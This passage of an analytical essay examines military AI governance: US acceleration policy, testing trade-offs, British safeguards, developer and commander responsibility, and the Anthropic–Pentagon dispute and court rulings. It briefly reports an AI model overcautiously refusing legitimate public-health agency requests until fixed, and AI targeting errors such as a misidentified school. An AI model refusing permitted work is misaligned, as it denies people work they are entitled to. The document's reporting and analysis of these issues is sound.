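He also redefines responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, a demand at the centre of the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. There is a fair case for both rules, since a planning assistant that shades its answers plans badly, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But the memorandum's section on responsible AI does not deal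 with errors such as misidentifying a school, which a truthful model with no supplier restrictions can still make.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth neither mentions the department's ethical principles nor explicitly rescinds its policy on human control of weapons, so commanders may interpret the remaining rules differently or ignore them. This could also cause delays, since an officer who does not know which rules still apply may well stop and ask a lawyer.

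### From the principles of 2020 to the order of June 2026

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In 2022 the department published a plan for implementing the principles, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which contained 64 efforts.

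Much of this work remained unfinished. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that basic AI policies the department ordered in February 2022 were still drafts in June 2024. It warned that the resulting confusion about roles might be keeping the department from getting the full benefits of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a later investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

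These findings weaken the claim that responsible AI slowed the Pentagon down. A small office can delay projects if each one needs its approval, but GAO's complaint was that this office lacked the staff to do its own work. The department had responsible AI principles for six years but built few of the processes that could have delayed or helped projects.

President Trump changed the balance between speed and testing again on 5 June. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But he also required military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and called for "rigorous" testing. He gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods, and asked for an AI test range if Congress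 funds it. Agencies must align their existing policies with the order, so Hegseth would contradict it if he kept treating testing as an obstacle.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations take the order's safeguards seriously. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy under President Biden, sees more continuity than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the responsible part.

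The order gave the department until 3 September to revise Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department does not appear to have published a revised version. Senators have proposed writing some of the directive's rules into law. Their defence bill would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill matters more because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive requirements set by statute.

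### What a delay costs

Defence against drones is the strongest case for speed, because attackers change their drones often and people die while the defenders wait for equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In November, Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced in September, as an answer to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology.

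Suppose a new drone jammer would save the lives of ten soldiers a month, so three more months of testing would lead to 30 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the jammer has a fault that disrupts the navigation of civilian aircraft, and that the tests would find it in time for engineers to fix it. If the fault would kill 50 people, skipping the tests would cause ten deaths on average, fewer than the delay would, so the army should field the jammer at once. If the fault would kill 200, the average would be 40, and the army should test first.

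So even if delay leads to deaths, that doesn't settle whether to delay. The average also doesn't show who dies. Delay kills the army's own soldiers, whose deaths the army will count and feel, while the fault kills airline passengers who never agreed to take part.

In peacetime, if there is a 1% chance that war will begin during the three months of testing, the delay leads to at most 0.3 deaths on average. Hegseth tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in this example means counting 30 deaths instead of less than one. American forces have since fought in Iran, and the higher figure may be right for the equipment they use there. Hegseth could also argue that a delay now might still matter in a war two years away, because crews need time to learn and factories need time to expand. Crews can, however, train on a jammer during testing.

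Projects can also spend longer waiting for a test range than using it. If a project waits eight weeks for a range and tests for two, a second range could save most of that time without cutting any trials. The test range in the June order might help in this way, while a waiver from Hegseth's board would save all ten weeks but produce no evidence. The department can also write procedures for fast work, as it did in its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

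### Redesign, trust and withdrawal

Defenders of responsible innovation say that early ethical work prevents expensive redesign later. This is plausible, but for defence it remains mostly an assertion. Changes tend to cost more once a design is fixed, and the Dutch patient record system was abandoned for lack of early work. However, that failure does not show how often early work succeeds, and teams may also spend months on problems that would never have arisen. The Athena AI case cannot settle the question without a comparison project.

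They also say that people use systems they trust. The Pentagon made trust the goal of its 2022 plan for this reason, and the UK Ministry of Defence regards its principles as key to earning the trust of everyone from operators to the wider public. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, whom Oliverio quotes in the article on the oversight office, goes further and would treat responsible AI as "the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that testing helps operators learn a system's strengths and limits. Good tests should help crews decide when to rely on a system. They might also lead crews to rely on it less, which would be an improvement if the system is often wrong.

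The American department may soon have figures on AI use, but they will be hard to interpret. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions. He has also ordered a budget review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. Under those incentives, a unit might use software it distrusts to keep its money, and high usage would then reflect the budget rules rather than confidence in the software. A measure of mission impact would be much more informative if it compared units with and without the software.

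A third premise, that rushed systems get withdrawn and so haste saves no time in the end, is only sometimes true. The Defense Innovation Unit paused L3Harris's contract after the drone boat collision, but other systems stay in service. The US Army modified the M16 rifle after it failed in combat in Vietnam and kept using it for decades. The Navy still flies its Triton drones in configurations it has not operationally tested.

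This weakens the premise but does little to support the case for haste. A flawed system that stays in service can keep failing, as the M16 did, until somebody finds the money to repair it, whereas withdrawing it prevents further harm. An institution that has spent years asking for a weapon will also find it hard to give that weapon up.

### Ukraine and the fast cycle

Ukraine is the hardest case for anyone who wants more deliberation before a weapon enters service. Ukrainian drone makers hear directly from crews at the front and change their designs within weeks. When jammers cut the radio links to small attack drones, both sides changed frequencies and later controlled drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. No committee could have planned these changes in advance, because each depended on what the enemy did next, and a developer who insisted on foreseeing every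 countermeasure would have delivered nothing.

The Ukrainian method is fast, but it also includes some responsible innovation. Ukrainian developers are far more responsive than a contractor with a fixed specification, and they include operators continuously, without workshops. Hegseth's wish for feedback within days is also partly a wish for responsiveness.

But feedback works best for failures that happen often and that crews notice. Suppose crews fly 200 missions a day and jamming defeats 40% of them. The developer will hear of 80 failures each day. Suppose the drone's software mistakes a civilian van for a military truck once in 2,000 missions, and crews notice one in five of these mistakes. The developer will receive a report about once every 50 days. If the developer releases a new version of the software every two weeks, about three in four versions will be replaced before crews report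 any of these mistakes, though each version will have made between one and two on average.

Crews will also report the problems that matter to them. A pilot whose drone loses its signal has good reason to report it, but one who has hit the wrong van may not know it or may not want to say so, and the people in the van have no way to report the mistake. Someone has to anticipate such mistakes, include vans in the tests and arrange for analysts to review the recorded footage. Rapid iteration helps developers foresee some failures, since last week's are a good guide to next week's, but it cannot replace the work of anticipating rare mistakes and harm to people who cannot give feedback.

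The US defence department's strategy relies on learning faster than its enemies, which also depends on someone keeping a record of the lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a 2026 review that drew on 13 AI purchases by several agencies, recommended that they share what they learn.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a partnership that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, signed on 24 August. It makes Britain the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This data should be better than any Britain could produce in training exercises, but it comes from one war, with its own terrain, weather, vehicles and civilian habits. Software that recognises trucks well along the Ukrainian front may do worse in a Baltic city. British developers would have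 to test it there because British crews have no combat reports of their own to send back.

### British spending and British guardrails

Cole and Wilkinson fear that Britain is adopting military AI too fast for its safeguards to keep up. The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and Burnham agreed an AI partnership with the United States in September, after the Ukrainian agreement. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI, and warn that investment without these measures could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

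They support this with cases from recent wars. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths there from a weapon with no human involvement. In Iran, an American strike hit a school after an AI system reportedly identified it as a target from out-of-date data and human checks failed to catch the error. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but it is uncertain whether speed caused it. Out-of-date data can mislead a slow process too, and a Russian developer might have released the same drone after years of careful testing if it did not count killing civilians as a failure.

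Other critics focus on transparency. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. A freedom of information request revealed that the Ministry leaves individual staff to check AI output, as Thomas (2026) reported in November in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

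That may not breach JSP 936, because the Ministry excludes common office software from the directive when the material it produces carries little risk, and makes the user responsible for checking the output. If the software does fall within the directive, the Ministry requires documents to state that AI helped to produce them. Without a central record, the Ministry will find it hard to tell whether staff follow that rule, or whether they have correctly judged a policy paper to be low-risk.

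JSP 936 already obliges British teams to test their systems, which also complicates the call for mandatory testing. Critics can fairly object that the Ministry lets teams that cannot yet comply proceed with a plan to comply later, and that it can change the directive, which is its own policy, without asking Parliament. The $6.6 billion does not in itself show that safeguards are falling behind. The Ministry could help settle the question by publishing how much of the money pays for testing and how many systems are in service on the basis of a plan to comply.

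## What developers are responsible for

Developers settle much of what commanders and operators can do with a system before either group first sees it. Companies make the choices that shape military AI long before any force deploys it, as Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

### Choices that commanders and operators inherit

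Developers choose the training data, which largely determines what the software can recognise. If they trained the reconnaissance drone on footage of summer fields, a commander who receives it in January cannot make it recognise vehicles under snow, and can only keep it on the ground or wait for a new version. Bruun and Bo (2025) note in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that people often raise bias in debates about military AI but rarely discuss in depth how it leads to harm. Bias could lead to harm if, for example, most of the men carrying long objects in the training footage were fighters. The software may then label a man carrying a shovel as a "fighter", and the operator will see only that label.

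The information on a screen affects what an operator thinks to question. In 2024 the British defence laboratory Dstl published a hypothetical case in which software recommended an airstrike that killed an excessive number of civilians. The software had not shown the limits of its data on civilian movements or given a clear rationale. Dstl thought the commander might have sought more intelligence if it had. Sari and Evans agree that developers must give operators whatever they need to check that a system is working lawfully, but they do not accept that a poor screen excuses the commander.

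Developers decide what the software logs, and investigators rely on those logs when something goes wrong. If the software stores only its final label, investigators cannot tell whether the image was blurred or the operator dismissed a warning. Developers also decide who can read the log. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies national security users with a version of its model Claude that records risk scores for their requests. Anthropic cannot see those scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This protects secrets but means the developer may learn of a failure only if the customer reports it.

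Finally, developers decide how a system fails. If warning software crashes and leaves its last picture on the screen, an operator may think the lack of new warnings means there is no threat. A red banner reporting the crash would prevent that, but developers have to build it in before the mission. Software can also fail by refusing requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

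### Setting a threshold

Suppose an operator picks out vehicles as possible targets, and software warns if one may be carrying civilians. The software gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 100 and raises a warning if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. In one day it scores 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 carry civilians and 800 are military. An analyst needs three minutes to check each warning.

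| Threshold | Civilian vehicles missed | False warnings | All warnings | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 24 | 184 | 9.2 hours |
| 50 | 16 | 96 | 280 | 14 hours |
| 20 | 4 | 320 | 516 | 25.8 hours |

A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false warnings, as with the classifier that flags protected people. A developer who cared only about civilians might therefore choose a threshold of 20.

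But suppose the unit has only 14 hours of analysts' time a day. Analysts can check every warning with the threshold at 50, but only 280 of the 516 with it at 20. If crews attack the vehicles with unchecked warnings, they will hit about 94 civilian vehicles, including about 90 that the software correctly flagged and the four it missed. They would hit 16 at a threshold of 50 and 40 at a threshold of 80. If the commander instead forbids attacks on vehicles with unchecked warnings, crews will hit only the four civilian vehicles the software missed, but about 146 military vehicles will escape.

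The developer therefore cannot choose a good threshold without knowing how many analysts the unit has and what its commander will order. The developer could let the commander adjust the threshold, but the commander would then need the whole table, and the developer may be the only one with the test results to fill it in. If the commander had only a dial marked "sensitivity", with no figures, he or she would take the blame for a setting without knowing its effects.

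In software that nominates targets, a lower threshold marks more civilians for attack. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) lists such thresholds among the industry choices that affect whether a force can obey the law.

### Law, contract and conscience

Because developers make these choices, they should document the conditions in which a system works and test it outside the laboratory with the people who will use it. They should disclose the failures they know about and share what they know about the system when they deliver it, which may mean training analysts as well as sending a manual. They should also keep correcting the system after it enters service.

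Few laws require developers to do any of this. International humanitarian law applies primarily to states, and Sari and Evans found a distinct lack of international rules requiring companies to design only systems that a force can use lawfully. National law sets some limits. In Britain it is a crime to aid or abet a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, such as an attack that the attacker knows will cause excessive civilian harm, and employees who supply AI for such an attack could be liable. The British government must also refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that someone will use the product to commit a serious violation. Both rules concern how people use a system, so they have little effect on a company designing one in peacetime.

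| Duty | Where a developer's obligation mainly comes from |
|---|---|
| Avoid helping anyone commit a war crime | Criminal law |
| Obtain a licence before exporting military AI | Export law |
| Document the system's limits | Contract, if the buyer asks; otherwise ethics |
| Test outside the laboratory | Contract or ethics, although the law obliges many states to review new weapons |
| Disclose known failures | Contract, and the ordinary law against deceiving a buyer; ethics where the buyer did not ask |
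| Hand over knowledge | Contract |
| Keep correcting the system | Contract while support lasts; ethics afterwards |

Contracts can set out many of developers' duties, as the Australian assurance plan was meant to. Bruun and Goussac suggest that states could require suppliers to disclose anything relevant to legal compliance. They also want states to remain able to check suppliers' claims themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence has a template for a "model card", a short document describing a model and its performance. The ministry wrote its AI directive for its own staff, so the directive is likely to affect suppliers mainly through their contracts.

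Many companies lack the expertise to do more without help. Bruun and Goussac found few references to international humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic and BAE Systems. The British directive tells developers to get their own legal advice about their products, but a start-up's lawyer cannot decide for the British state how many civilians a system may fail to detect. Sari and Evans object that only the government can decide what the law requires of Britain, and say the ministry should turn its answer into performance requirements.

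UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office are trying to fill part of this gap. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines covering a company's work from design to maintenance after deployment. UNIDIR launched the project at the 2026 REAIM summit on responsible military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America, the Japan Defense Technology Foundation and some that chose to remain anonymous, but contributing does not commit a company to anything.

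A voluntary framework could be useful if procurement officials copy its guidelines into contracts. But companies that help write the guidelines may weaken them. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this danger in international policymaking. When contributors are anonymous, it is harder for outsiders to judge whose interests the guidelines serve.

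### Many hands

Even a conscientious developer may be one of a dozen people who worked on a system, and when blame is shared that widely, it can happen that nobody is held responsible. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands". AI adds more contributors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge.

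Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model, and a defence contractor builds it into software that summarises intelligence reports. The company then releases a new version of the model that writes shorter summaries and usually leaves out the date of each sighting. The contractor checks the statements in the summaries and finds that they are true. An officer reads that fighters are using a building, but does not learn that the sighting is three months old and that a family has since moved in.

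The company that supplied the model never promised to include dates, the contractor did not change its own software, and the subcontractor's map was correct. Each component passed its own test. But someone could have tested the whole system after the update, and the contractor was in the best position to do so because it had chosen the model and knew how officers would use the summaries. A buyer can prevent many such failures by making one company responsible for how the parts work together and requiring every supplier to announce changes in advance. Some mistakes will still be missed, but it will be clear who should have looked for them.

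### Are developers too remote to blame?

Developers can reasonably argue that they are too far from an attack to deserve blame for it. An engineer who set a threshold in 2024 could not know who would be in a particular vehicle in 2026, and had no access to the intelligence about the target. A legal reviewer, a trials unit, a procurement committee, a commander and an operator all stood between the engineer and the attack, and any of them might have stopped it. Developers can also argue that if makers were responsible for everything their customers did, nobody would sell armies even ordinary equipment such as trucks.

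This is a good argument if the commander knew about the system's weakness and accepted it, but it fails if the developer concealed the weakness. Suppose a company tells a commander that its software misses 2% of civilian vehicles, when its own tests showed 20%. The commander has accepted a much smaller risk than the real one, and the company is responsible for the difference.

American law reflects this in part. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the father of a Marine helicopter copilot who had drowned after a crash. It held that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

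Responsibility for foreseeable misuse is harder to judge. If trials show that most crews stop reading warnings after the first hundred in a shift, a crew that ignores the next one is at fault, but so is the company if it could have redesigned the warnings and did not. Sometimes no redesign would help, as when a government wants to hunt dissidents with a reconnaissance drone and needs the drone to work well. The developer's only safeguard then may be to refuse the sale.

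Developers are also more directly involved in wars than they used to be. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that suppliers will need to constantly monitor and update many AI products during use, and that some forces will depend on suppliers' advice. An engineer who adjusts targeting software during a war may know a lot about the attacks it is used for. Distance from the front doesn't guarantee safety either, since Iran struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

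### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can put conditions on a sale instead of refusing it. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude for work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

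In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on assurances about two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of the models and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. But Anthropic also said that removing them would contradict its deeply held values, so its reasons were partly moral.

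The department refused to accept any restrictions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Judging by these public statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should make the final decision than about what the department would do.

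On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk and might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later described the measures much more narrowly. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply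 Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The department issued the formal designation on 3 March. One of the two statutes it used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified applying this to an American company by writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operational decisions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

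Armed forces have good reason to worry about this kind of control. An officer whose base is under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. The supplier also trains each new version of its model, and a buyer might not notice a harmful change in time.

### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, one for each statute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it. The government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin found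 that this distrust was based on the company's public criticism.

Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the statute. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because on 4 March Michael had emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

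On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war.

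The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

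By late November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and the department can keep Claude out of the systems the designation covers.

### Who decides on lawful uses

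Many people think that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces use lawful technology. MeriTalk reported that after the April decision Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

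One democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A practical argument is that a commander who combined products from twenty suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to obey all twenty lists.

These arguments are strong against a supplier that interferes with a product after selling it, but weaker against one that states its conditions before the sale, because the government can reject those conditions and buy from someone else, as Hegseth said it could. A limit to "lawful" use may also be looser than it sounds, because government lawyers often interpret the law in secret and legislators may take years to respond to what AI makes possible.

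Anthropic's two limits also rest on different reasons. If a developer knows that its model cannot reliably select and attack people without supervision, it has a duty to say so, just as it should disclose that a drone cannot see in fog. The department could test that claim, and the technical case for the weapons limit would disappear if a later model did well enough. The surveillance limit was partly technical too, because Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but it rested more on a view of what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. A company may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but knowing how a model works gives it no special authority on what governments should be allowed to do.

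Both limits were hard to enforce because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. This makes the fear of a supplier's veto less convincing, but it also means the limits gave the public little protection. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes to remedy this by combining carefully worded limits with audits that respect military secrecy. It would prohibit autonomous targeting without human control but allow missile defence, which a broad ban on autonomous weapons could rule out. The former employee expected the Pentagon not to want any such terms.

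## What commanders are responsible for

A commander usually receives a system that other people have designed, tested and bought, and decides whether to use it on a particular day. A commander who uses it also decides where, for how long and against what it may operate, which checks people must make before an attack, and when to stop. These decisions can affect civilians as much as the quality of the software does.

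### Setting the limits

A commander might send a group of armed drones to search an area for rocket launchers and attack any they recognise. Suppose their software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher. The commander cannot improve the software, but does decide how many lorries the drones will encounter, which affects how many they are likely to attack by mistake.

| Orders | Civilian lorries per km² per hour | Lorries the drones see | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
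|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km² for one hour at night | 0.2 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 km² for one hour by day | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 km² for six hours by day | 2 | 240 | 91% |

These figures are based on the assumption that every lorry has the same independent risk of being mistaken for a launcher. If the drones always mistake one particular model for a launcher, the errors will cluster, and a village whose farmers all drive that model will suffer most of them.

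Tight limits also have a military drawback, because a launcher just outside the area can keep firing. The commander might instead narrow the target description to launchers that have just fired, which would exclude farm lorries. The commander could also have an operator confirm each target, but this requires a working radio link and enough time for the operator to check.

Commanders should decide in advance what will end a mission, such as fog, refugees on the road or a first wrongful attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires an autonomous weapon to break off or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. This safeguard works only if the commander has specified both.

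The directive also binds combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as space. They must use these weapons in ways that match the weapons' design, testing and approval and the operators' training. A commander who sent drones tested only over desert into a city would probably breach that rule even if no civilian died.

### Command responsibility in law

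Commanders, like anyone else, are responsible for crimes they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be held responsible for crimes they fail to prevent or punish. An American military commission applied the doctrine harshly in 1945, when it sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines.

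Additional Protocol I put the doctrine into a treaty. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol by people under their control, and to suppress and report any that occur. Commanders must also make sure their subordinates know the rules. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

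Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes commanders criminally liable before that court for crimes committed by their forces. Prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. They must also show that the commander knew about the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them for investigation.

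Liability under Article 86 depends on the information a commander had, while Article 28 can also apply to a commander who had none because he or she never asked. ICC judges interpreted Article 28 this way in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. His case also shows how hard such charges are to prove. The court convicted Bemba in 2016, but appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

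Australia and the United Kingdom have joined both treaties and the United States neither. Russia has joined only the protocol.

### Where "should have known" strains

Both articles cover crimes committed by people. A drone cannot commit a crime, so if it kills civilians while its operator follows orders in good faith, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. A prosecutor would then have to charge the commander for the attack itself. The Rome Statute's default rule requires proof that the commander meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a system they launch kills unforeseeably where nobody can observe it.

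But a system can be predictable overall even when its individual attacks are not. Nobody can say which lorry the drones that search 20 km² for six hours will attack, but the commander can expect them to attack at least one. A court could plausibly treat that expectation as knowledge. If the drones search 5 km² for one hour by day, a wrongful attack is unlikely on any single mission, but the chance of at least one over 50 such missions is above 99%. Judges may therefore see a wrongful attack as bad luck if they consider it separately, but as something the commander should have known would happen if they consider the whole campaign.

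International courts also differ on recklessness, so the same order could be a crime before one court but not another. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one, while ICC judges have mostly held that the default rule in the court's statute excludes recklessness.

Commanders may also be unaware of a problem because nobody told them about it. Courts judge them on the information reasonably available at the time, as an American tribunal did in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. If a developer has hidden the drones' error rate, this principle protects the commander. It should protect the commander much less after the first wrongful attack, because that attack is a warning. A commander who never has anyone review the footage may miss the warning, but Article 28 can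 cover this sort of ignorance.

Some systems may be too unpredictable even for estimates like those in the table. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If nobody can give even a rough error rate, a commander cannot judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and so should not launch.

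### Named officers in Australia and Britain

A ministry can name in advance the people who will answer for a system if something goes wrong. Under the Australian Department of Defence's March 2026 policy, the Accountable Officer must choose a suitable "control model", which describes how users and the system interact and how people keep control throughout its operation. When the officer hands the system on, the documented handover must cover the model and its limitations. The officer must also ensure that users are trained in proportion to the risk. Delegating authority down the chain of command does not reduce the officer's accountability.

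The department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who run equipment programmes and do not order attacks. Commanders fall under the general rule that all defence officials are accountable for their own contributions. This division is reasonable because one person answers for fielding the drone and another for sending it over a village. But it depends on the commander being told the drone's known limits, and the next Accountable Officer is the only person the policy explicitly requires the outgoing one to tell.

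An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who must approve a target recommended by AI. It imagines a commander who receives a recommendation at 2:47 am from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", then improvises a procedure and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

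The target is one of seven on a list. If all seven have a score of 0.94 and that score is accurate, there is about a 35% chance that at least one target is wrong (1 − 0.94⁷). A commander who sees the targets one at a time, each with a high score, could easily miss this.

Allies describe the human role differently. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain wants meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia did not join them. The Cove's article argues that the allied formulas rest on the same law but imply different procedures, training and records. Australian commanders still answer to Australian law when deployed with allies, but the article argues that in practice Australians on these deployments follow whichever standard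 the partner built into the tool.

Until doctrine is updated, the article suggests that units write their own procedures. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising anything. In another, the unit flags targets that come from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin. The flag does not stop the strike, but it leads to extra documentation and a later review. Both procedures are sensible, but reading out a confidence score does not make it more reliable.

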